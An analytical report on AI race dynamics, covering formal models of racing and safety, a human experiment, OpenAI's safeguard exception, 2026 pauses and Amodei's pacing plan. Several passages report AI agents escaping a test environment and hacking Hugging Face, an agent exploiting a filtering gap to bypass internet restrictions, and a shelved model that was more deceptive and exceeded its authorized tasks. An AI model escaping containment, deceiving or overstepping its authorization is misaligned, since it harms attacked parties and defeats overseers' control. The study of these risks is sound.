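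Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. According to UChicago Harris, more resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can spend more on safety as well as speed. A follower that saves money by copying also has more to spend. If the model is right, this is less dangerous in a small market than in a crowded one, but cheap copying tends to make the market more crowded.

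*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts ordinary research and development with a race to AGI. In ordinary research and development, safety testing delays a company and, at worst, loses it money and damages its reputation. In a race to AGI, testing helps determine whether the winner gets something valuable or causes a disaster for everyone. Fear of losing to a rival can still lead developers to skip testing, because a developer that thinks its rival would cause the same disaster anyway can't reduce the danger by letting the rival go first.

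Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold when the harm from a disaster falls mainly on whoever causes it. In that case, however, a state no longer has a reason to deploy early just to stop its rival from causing a disaster.

### The prize, the hazard and the length of a takeoff

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures how much the prize for being first and the sharing of harm each speed up a race. The model covers a takeoff, which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5 percent of its compute to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to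 build up, so in most of the cases Gan considers, an extra month of takeoff lowers the total hazard, which is the danger summed over the whole takeoff.

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. The discount rate appears *N* times because each lab considers only its own share of the hazard it creates. With three labs, *r* at 0.0025, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, the threshold is about 0.083. A common rule that sets one research share for all the labs has a threshold of only *r*, or 0.0025, because it counts the full hazard and gives no lab a head start.

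| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, a head start counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, a head start counts for nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule, or sharing all findings at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

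The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and chose *κ* to make this an equilibrium. Only the outcomes under the other arrangements are results of the model. If Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so the rule still reduces the risk, but the stakes are lower.

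Under the common rule, the labs spend almost nothing on capability research for almost six years. They lose little by doing so because the model counts only what they are worth at the end. It leaves out the revenue they earn from customers along the way and the public's gains from better AI. Labs also can't change their research share during the takeoff, even if one falls behind. The 69-month result is therefore better evidence that competition pushes labs to go too fast than of how long a takeoff should last.

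The rows that vary the value of a head start suggest how copying might help. If followers' copying halves the value of a month's head start, three labs spend 8 percent of their compute on capability research instead of 50 percent. But even when a head start is worth nothing, each lab ignores most of the harm it may cause the others, and the chance of catastrophe is twice as high as under a common rule. Gan also finds that the White House accord of September 2026 wouldn't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

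### Rivals that can respond to each other

In the real race, a developer can slow down, see what its rival does, and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed pace. There is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research.

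In this model, firms find it easier to hold back when the danger is greater. They race when the hazard is low. At high hazard they can sustain pacing, and endless racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. Either outcome is possible in the middle range, which in one numerical example runs from 0.5 to 1 on the model's measure of hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with a hazard of 0.9 and a leader slightly ahead of its follower. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the follower races until it draws level, and then both advance at that speed. A follower that is closing the gap is therefore not necessarily undermining restraint. In this example, the leader's choice depends more on what it expects the follower to do after catching up than on how close the follower is. If the follower would keep racing, the leader gets a payoff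 of 0.3448 by racing from the start, compared with 0.3396 by waiting for the follower to catch up and then resuming the race. That difference of only 1.5 percent is enough to rule out pacing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its model. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough. With the same profit figures and a constant hazard whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.8 makes the longest delay at which pacing can survive about four times as long.

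This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance is safest, but their teams choose a level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk they take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that breaks the pattern, but only after they see the break. That assumption fits frontier developers better, since they release models repeatedly. However, a developer that sees a rival's strong new model can't easily tell whether the rival broke an understanding or had a good idea.

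The models also differ on how rivals respond when one developer slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to more safety, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, if one of three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule achieves. After a small cut, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what a lab is worth without it, and speed up if it is small. RAND, a research organization, modelled the benefits of being first to AGI against the risks, and its results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

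### Why slow copying differs from full sharing

In Gan's model, immediate sharing of all findings slows the labs to the pace of the common rule. No lab can get ahead, so speed doesn't improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each lab also takes account of all the hazard its research adds, because that research advances every lab. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private, and also reach foreign rivals.

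Labs may still have much of their reason to race if copying takes time. Suppose followers need four months to copy an advance. A lab that gets one month ahead keeps that whole lead, because nobody has copied its work yet. Copying caps the lead at four months, but it doesn't reduce the reward for the first few weeks. In Gan's calibration, a four-month lead raises a lab's chance of winning against two equal rivals from 33 to 40 percent. This reasoning extends the model beyond what Gan analyses, but it suggests that a follower a few months behind is closer to the racing case than to the sharing case.

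Partial copying also leaves followers with separate systems that can fail in different ways. A follower that distils a leader's model gets the model's answers, but not the records of its safety tests or the staff who monitor its use. Under full sharing, every lab has the same safety knowledge, but when labs copy only capabilities, one lab can cause a disaster that another already knew how to prevent. Neither lab bears all the harm that its own haste causes.

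The American leaders publish less than their Chinese followers, so they can add the followers' discoveries to their own and may keep a lead that full sharing would remove. A leader that keeps its strongest model private, even for safety reasons, also lengthens the delay before rivals can see what it has. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain.

Faster copying may therefore make the race more dangerous at first and safer later. When copying takes many years, the leader has time to be careful. When it takes a few months, the leader feels threatened but can still profit from being first. When it is immediate and complete, there is nothing to gain from being first. This is a conjecture that combines results from several models, none of which tests the whole sequence. It also leaves out who would pay for research that everyone could copy at once. Gan assumes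 that contributing to the shared research has no separate cost.

### The assumptions that change the answer

The table shows which conditions make a close rival dangerous, harmless or even helpful. If a model doesn't include copying, the entry about copying is an inference from that model.

| Assumption | A close rival makes developers less careful if | It doesn't, or makes them more careful, if |
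|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | The lead shrinks but losing stays just as bad (Armstrong and colleagues) | A desperate follower catches up and no longer needs to gamble (Stafford and colleagues) |
| Value of winning | The first firm keeps a large advantage after rivals arrive (Choi and colleagues) | Copying removes most of that advantage (Choi and colleagues) |
| Shared or private harm | Everyone suffers from a disaster, and each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it adds (Gan) | Each lab counts all the hazard it adds (Gan), or both firms fear a disaster enough to wait for each other (Fudenberg and Koh) |
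| Speed of copying | Rivals need months to see or copy an advance (Fudenberg and Koh; Gan) | Every lab gets every finding at once (Gan) |

Shared harm, from a disaster that hurts everyone, can push developers toward more caution or less. It gives each developer a reason to want its rival to be careful, which can support mutual restraint if the two can respond to each other. But it also lets each developer ignore the harm it does to others. Gan calculates that if labs still competed for the prize but took full account of the hazard their own research adds, they would spend 3 percent of their compute on capability research instead of 50, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent.

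The value of winning is the hardest of the four to observe. Outsiders can estimate a lead from benchmark scores and a copying delay from release dates, but much of the value of being first depends on what developers believe about the future. Choi and colleagues list several sources of first-mover advantage, including that a leader can use its AI to speed up its own research. If a company expects this, easy copying of today's models hardly reduces how much it would lose by falling behind, so a close follower would make it less careful, as the formula *D*/*e* implies.

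## What leaders and followers do about safety under pressure

Formal models can't settle whether a close rival makes developers careless, but there is some evidence of how people and companies behave. It comes from an experiment in which two researchers paid volunteers to play a simplified AI race, and from the AI companies' own policies, delays and releases.

### The game behind the experiment

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race between two developers who choose in every round whether to be safe or unsafe. Safe development costs something and moves a developer forward one step, while unsafe development costs nothing and moves it *s* steps (*s* > 1). The winner gets a large prize *B*. But a developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that is unsafe half the time has half that probability.

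Suppose the race takes *W* safe rounds and the prize is much larger than anything the developers earn along the way. Two safe developers tie, so each earns *B*/(2*W*) per round. Two unsafe ones finish *s* times sooner, and each expects (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*) per round. The pair does better by being safe if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

However, an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. If half of all rivals are safe and half are unsafe, being safe pays better for an individual developer only if

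*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, both developers gain from rushing. Above 78 percent, the risk of a setback is enough to make them develop safely. In between, both would be better off if they both developed safely, but each is tempted not to. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that in a short race, safety regulation helps only there. In a very long race, where income earned during the race matters more than the prize for winning, they find that encouraging risk-taking is sometimes better.

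In many repeated games, players can keep each other cooperative by copying the other's last move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) report in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that this doesn't make the race safer. A developer that starts out safe against an unsafe rival falls behind in the first round, and copying the rival after that never closes the gap. It can help if safe developers slow down unsafe ones, for instance by refusing to work with them, or speed up other safe ones by sharing knowledge and staff. Punishing unsafe developers can also suppress useful risk-taking, while rewarding safe ones doesn't in this model.

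The results also depend on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) reports less unsafe development when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Its simulations used populations of 100 to about 1,000 players who imitate whoever is doing well, so they resemble a broad industry more than the three companies at the front of AI.

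### What the participants did

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game online. They recruited 471 participants and paired them, with each person playing a company. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people.

In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A Safe choice moved a player one step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, for an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

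Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, and a player who did lost everything earned in the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and the actual risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of Unsafe choices. The 10 percent maximum falls below the dilemma zone, 60 percent falls inside it and 90 percent falls above it, although Han and colleagues' thresholds apply only roughly to such a short race.

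The table gives a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules.

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, and the rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe do much worse than two who always choose Safe. But a player can beat a rival who always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe just once, which adds a risk of at most 10 percent. The temptation to edge ahead is therefore strong in all three groups.

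Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. Neither was confirmed. Participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, and the gambles they picked in a separate task didn't predict how they played.

The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But 69 percent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two groups, and the difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant in a regression that accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

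The other findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the registered predictions had failed. The clearest is that participants responded to their rival's choices. In a model without interactions between the factors, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were 2.4 times higher if the rival had just done so. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70 percent.

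Even this result depends on the method. In a fuller model, participants who had just chosen Safe had 1.9 times higher odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had chosen Unsafe. When the researchers accounted for each pair's general tendency to choose Unsafe, that fell to 1.3 times and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Some of the apparent response to rivals may therefore be a habit that a pair settled into early.

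The paper has weaker evidence for the claim in its title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. The next table shows that the effect of being ahead depended on what happened in the previous round. The figures combine coefficients from the paper's fullest model.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 26% lower |
| Participant chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 8% lower |
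| Participant chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 19% higher |
| Both chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

After two Safe choices, participants seem to have been more likely to choose Unsafe when behind than when ahead. Someone who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would do so 57 percent of the time when one step behind and 43 percent when one step ahead. This effect is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the model leaves out participants' first-round choices. Participants who had just chosen Unsafe seem, if anything, to have taken more risks when ahead.

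The result is mixed partly because choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to take risks from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their estimates don't isolate cause and effect.

### From participants to companies

The experiment didn't vary the level of competition. Every participant had one rival and could win the same prize, so the results can't show whether people are more careful without a rival, or with a distant one. A stronger test would randomly give one player in each pair a head start. In some pairs, the loser would also get part of the prize, as followers do when they copy a leader's model. If easy copying eases the pressure to race, players should choose Unsafe less often as the loser's share grows.

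Participants in the game also saw each other's choices after every round, whereas a company can see when a rival releases a model but not how many weeks of testing the rival skipped. A setback in the game hurt only the person who took the risk, while an AI disaster might hurt everyone. Participants decided alone, over about 20 minutes, for a bonus of at most £5. A company has staff who can object, and it may face regulators and lawsuits.

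The experiment suggests that people can behave riskily in a race even without an unusual appetite for risk. Companies might respond to each other in the same way, but testing that requires looking at what they do.

### When a rival's release can loosen safeguards

Some companies have said in advance how they might change their precautions if a rival is careless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, meaning it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability, meaning it creates a new kind of threat, also needs safeguards during development. But if another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

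The framework allows this exception only if OpenAI rigorously confirms that the situation has arisen and judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also has to announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove it.

OpenAI's internal advisers also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The framework requires OpenAI to announce changes to its requirements publicly, but not these routine judgments, so a rival's release can affect them less visibly.

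Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-sale filing as also making a slowdown conditional on what its rivals do, though OpenAI's exception is about safeguards rather than speed.

The reasoning behind OpenAI's exception is that a safeguard prevents less harm once the same capability is available elsewhere. Suppose 100 criminals want a model's help with a cyberattack, and 80 of them could get equally good help from a rival's unprotected model. OpenAI's safeguards then stop only the other 20, but they are still as expensive for the company and as inconvenient for its honest customers as before.

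This argument works better for misuse than for models that misbehave on their own. If an OpenAI agent breaks out of a test and hacks a company, the damage is just as great even if another developer's agent might have done the same. The framework's exception covers both kinds of risk.

It also depends on the rival's model being a good substitute. "High" is a threshold, and a follower may cross it months after the leader, when the leader's newest model is far more capable. The criminals would still gain a lot from the leader's model. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out loosening in that case, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

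The main objection is that the exception lets the least careful developer set the standard. If two companies have safeguards worth 10 on some scale and a third releases a similar model with safeguards worth 3, both careful companies could drop to just above 3 and still be more protective than the third. If the third company's model were open-weight, users could strip out its safeguards, so almost any protection on a closed model would be enough. Fortune (2025) reported that this part of the framework drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

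A threat to cut corners if a rival does may not keep the rival careful. The threat would deny the rival any lasting advantage from carelessness, but it amounts to copying the other player's last move, a strategy that didn't help in Han and colleagues' short races. And a follower that publishes its weights for other reasons, such as to attract users, may not care how OpenAI responds.

OpenAI said in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

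A company shortening its safety work as rivals get closer would be more direct evidence of corner-cutting. The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. Competitive pressure may explain the change, but automated tests may also have made the reviews faster.

### Delays that leaders accepted

OpenAI accepted delays several times in 2026 even though rivals were close, at least one of them at the government's request. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns.

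The next delay came after OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its research systems. It resumed smaller training runs, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI also required its most capable training runs to use a new monitoring system, which adds about 20 percent to their compute.

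On September 20, an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the wider pause just after a disclosure on September 25. The whole pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, so the wider pause lasted about a week.

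OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

OpenAI held back a newer model in the same month that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's released model, GPT-6 Astra, on the Artificial Analysis index. This timing makes the decision the strongest case against the idea that pressure from close rivals always overrides caution. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

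It is harder to say how much ground OpenAI lost by pausing in September. The pause lasted eleven days, about a sixth of the 64 days by which K3.1 Pro trailed the closed models when its weights came out. But OpenAI's nearest rivals were Anthropic and Google, which may have been only days or weeks away. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself described the pause as a competitive setback.

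These delays don't show that OpenAI was careful throughout. The Next Web reports that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped in July. A hurried developer might skip monitoring, but the report doesn't show that OpenAI skipped it because of a rival. OpenAI accepted the 20 percent cost only after the failure.

OpenAI had reasons besides safety to stop. Condon describes lawmakers and technical experts pressing AI companies to slow down. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman says the shift toward safety will have downsides but will be worth it to maintain confidence in American developers. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product as well as a dangerous one. In these cases, caution and commercial interest partly coincided, which the simplest models of racing leave out.

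Leaders facing the same followers also behaved differently. In August, while OpenAI was slowing work on Astra, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were about the same distance ahead of Chinese followers, so that distance can't explain the difference. Anthropic may have had better safeguards or been more willing to take a risk.

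A leader's own rules can also become stricter as its models improve. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model with Critical capability in hacking, which meant it needed stronger safeguards. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation, a goal, so the paper states what the company intends more than it describes what the company does.

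### Why a follower might do less

Followers face the same temptation to save time and may give in to it more often. scaling01 says American companies spend longer on safety testing before they release a model than Chinese followers do, though a short test can be better than a long one. If this difference is real, it could come from being behind, small budgets, open release or different rules.

The experiment gives only modest support to the idea that being behind makes developers less careful about safety, though the race model by Stafford and colleagues shows how a follower might take risks to catch up. If being behind were the main reason, followers should become more careful once they catch up. Developers outside China that trail the leaders, such as Meta and Mistral, should also behave like Chinese developers that are similarly far behind.

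Small budgets are a less convincing explanation for skipping monitoring. Z.ai's final training runs cost about $26 million. Monitoring as expensive as OpenAI's would add 20 percent to that, or about $5 million, which is 2.4 percent of Z.ai's research compute budget. Other precautions could be harder for a small company to afford. A team of biologists or security experts costs about the same whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it takes a larger share of a small company's income.

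Open release has the most certain effect, because it limits a developer's precautions whatever its budget or rules. The developer has to do all its safety work before publication, which ought to make testing more important. But it also knows that users can remove its safeguards, so it has less reason to fund them.

Leaders and followers also face different rules. OpenAI published a separate governance framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Some of what leaders publish about safety is therefore a response to legal requirements, and a company outside those laws could do similar work without publishing it. Chinese developers have to deal with censorship, so they may put a lot of effort into controlling what a model writes about politics, which does little to stop it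 from helping with a cyberattack.

Alibaba could help separate these causes because it releases some models openly and keeps others closed, with the same budget and under the same government. If it tests its closed models more thoroughly than equally capable open ones, open release probably matters more than lagging or money. If it tests both equally thoroughly, the cause is more likely something that affects the whole company.

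### Whether distilled models inherit safeguards

A follower that trains on a leader's outputs gets very little of the leader's safety work, because many safeguards aren't in the text that the leader's model sends to users. OpenAI's framework lists several kinds of safeguards, and the next table describes what would happen to each in a distilled model.

| Safeguard | Does the student model get it from the teacher? | What happens once the student's weights are public |
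|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | Partly, if the training data contain refusals | Users can train it away |
| Monitoring of how people use the model | No | Only whoever runs the model can do it |
| Restricting access to trusted users | No | Anyone can download the model |
| Evidence that the model follows instructions and doesn't deceive | No, because the student is a different model | Outsiders can test it, but nobody can recall it |

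Refusals are the safety behavior most likely to carry over in distillation, because a student model can learn to decline requests from examples of the teacher doing so. But a follower distilling a model is usually collecting useful answers, and if it filters out the teacher's failed outputs, it will probably discard the refusals too. The follower can still add its own safety training afterwards.

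The teacher model's safeguards affect which skills a distiller can collect. Anthropic says Z.ai found this when it tried to collect Fable's hacking skills. But a student model can also get better at hacking by learning ordinary programming, which no safeguard would block. Distillation can therefore transfer much of a dangerous ability without most of its safeguards.

When OpenAI distils a new model from one of its own that is below the High level, its framework ordinarily requires no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in capability. This works because a model distilled from a harmless one is usually harmless too. The same reasoning doesn't apply when a follower distils one of the leaders' best models, because those models are dangerous enough to need safeguards.

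## Whether a leader can slow down while rivals copy

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan for pacing, which means deliberately advancing frontier capabilities more slowly than a developer could. Much of the dispute that followed was about whether a leader can slow down when its followers are only months behind and are copying it.

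### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it now does more of the work of building new AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is OpenAI's July incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being told to. The attacks did little economic damage. But Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

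Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers couldn't learn much about alignment from the weak models of the time, but today's models give them plenty to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

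The plan has three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

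Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for other companies. This step would let outsiders check whether Anthropic kept a later promise to slow down, though it doesn't slow the company down itself. For the second step, Amodei expects that some kinds of coordination between companies will need government help because they raise legal problems.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes American legislation with five elements. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits so that AI doesn't fully take over the work of improving itself, and it would pace frontier development more generally. Amodei still rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

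### The case against slowing down

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI companies should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports both remarks. President Trump had taken the same position in May, when he cancelled the signing of an order on frontier AI. According to Fortune (2026), he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". He later signed the order, which made cooperation voluntary.

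Johnson objects to a moratorium, which Amodei doesn't propose. But a long enough slowdown could also use up a lead. Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

Beijing objects to a different part of the plan, in which Amodei asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against distillation, chip smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. China's commerce ministry said the essay was more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that the ministry treated an executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. Stan also quotes a stronger objection from Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who says Amodei accepts that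 pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet openly wants to widen the American lead.

Others suspect that Anthropic is acting out of self-interest. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst whom Qi quotes, predicts that no company will really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and objects to letting the industry police itself. A slowdown that applied to everyone would protect whoever was ahead. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also responded favourably, even though a general slowdown would make it harder for their companies to overtake Anthropic. Their support is a reason to doubt that the idea only serves the leader, though they have sacrificed little for it so far.

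Another objection is that a small lead in models may matter little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written before this dispute, argues that China accepts having models one to two years behind America's and plans to win by putting AI into robots, factories and weapons sooner. If so, Johnson and Bessent are worrying about the lead in models when the lead in deployment matters more, as Ding's work on diffusion would also suggest.

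The same essay estimates that the main safety rules under discussion when it was written would add 1 to 2 percent to training costs, which would reduce a tenfold American compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. Those rules mostly require companies to disclose safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. Pacing would set a leader back far more, so this estimate doesn't show that a leader could slow down and stay ahead.

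### The argument from compute

Parrack (2026), of the research organization Forethought, responds directly to the officials' worry and argues for pacing in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* In the paper, pacing means keeping frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that companies use for it, while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack assumes that pacing is a good idea for safety reasons and asks only whether it would harm American national security. His main argument can be put as four premises.

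1. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.
2. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable.
3. The American lab can therefore spend less compute on research and still keep up with the Chinese one.
4. It can spend the rest on safety, security and deployment.

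The speed advantage in premise 2 is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers can't usefully run every experiment at once. Parrack's two figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. By that rule, an American lab that cut its research compute to 57 percent of its current level would still have twice as much as the Chinese lab and work about 1.4 times as fast. At 29 percent, the two would work at the same speed. The 3.5-fold figure is low for some pairs of companies, such as Anthropic and MiniMax, whose compute spending differs more than tenfold by Epoch AI's count.

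In Parrack's calculation, the United States has nine units of compute to China's one. If China puts half of its unit into research, the United States can match that half and have 8.5 units left for deployment, 17 times what China has left. Parrack thinks this would let the United States field several AI defenders for each Chinese AI attacker. But an army or a hospital must be able to use those extra agents, and the evidence on adoption suggests that this takes more than compute. Outnumbering the attackers also wouldn't guarantee a successful defence, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

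Parrack also argues that pacing may slow a developer little or not at all, because careless haste causes setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehaviour by its agents. Parrack's argument works for a mild slowdown. If a developer loses two months a year to setbacks that a steadier pace would avoid, it could run at 83 percent of full speed and make the same progress. Slowing to half speed would lose it six months a year, far more than the two it would save by avoiding those setbacks.

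### How the compute advantage could fail

China's government might make its companies pool their chips while American companies remained rivals. Parrack says that each American lab could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own, but his ratios make this unlikely. If America has nine times China's compute but the American lab has only 3.5 times the Chinese lab's, then the Chinese lab's share of its country's compute is about 2.6 times the American lab's share. Suppose the American lab has 10 percent of American compute, which equals 90 percent of China's total. Matching half of China's compute would then take 56 percent of the lab's compute, and matching all of it would take slightly more than the lab has. Pooling could therefore cancel out one American lab's advantage, though not the country's. It would also leave China with less compute for its economy and armed forces.

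**Failed export controls** are a more serious threat. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the compute that each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China, the advantage would fall to about twofold. If Parrack's national ratio also fell from nine to two, and the advantage between labs shrank in proportion, the American lab would have 0.78 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, too little to slow down and still keep up. The projections cover only one year's new chips, so the balance of total compute would change more slowly, and a government could change course if it noticed in time.

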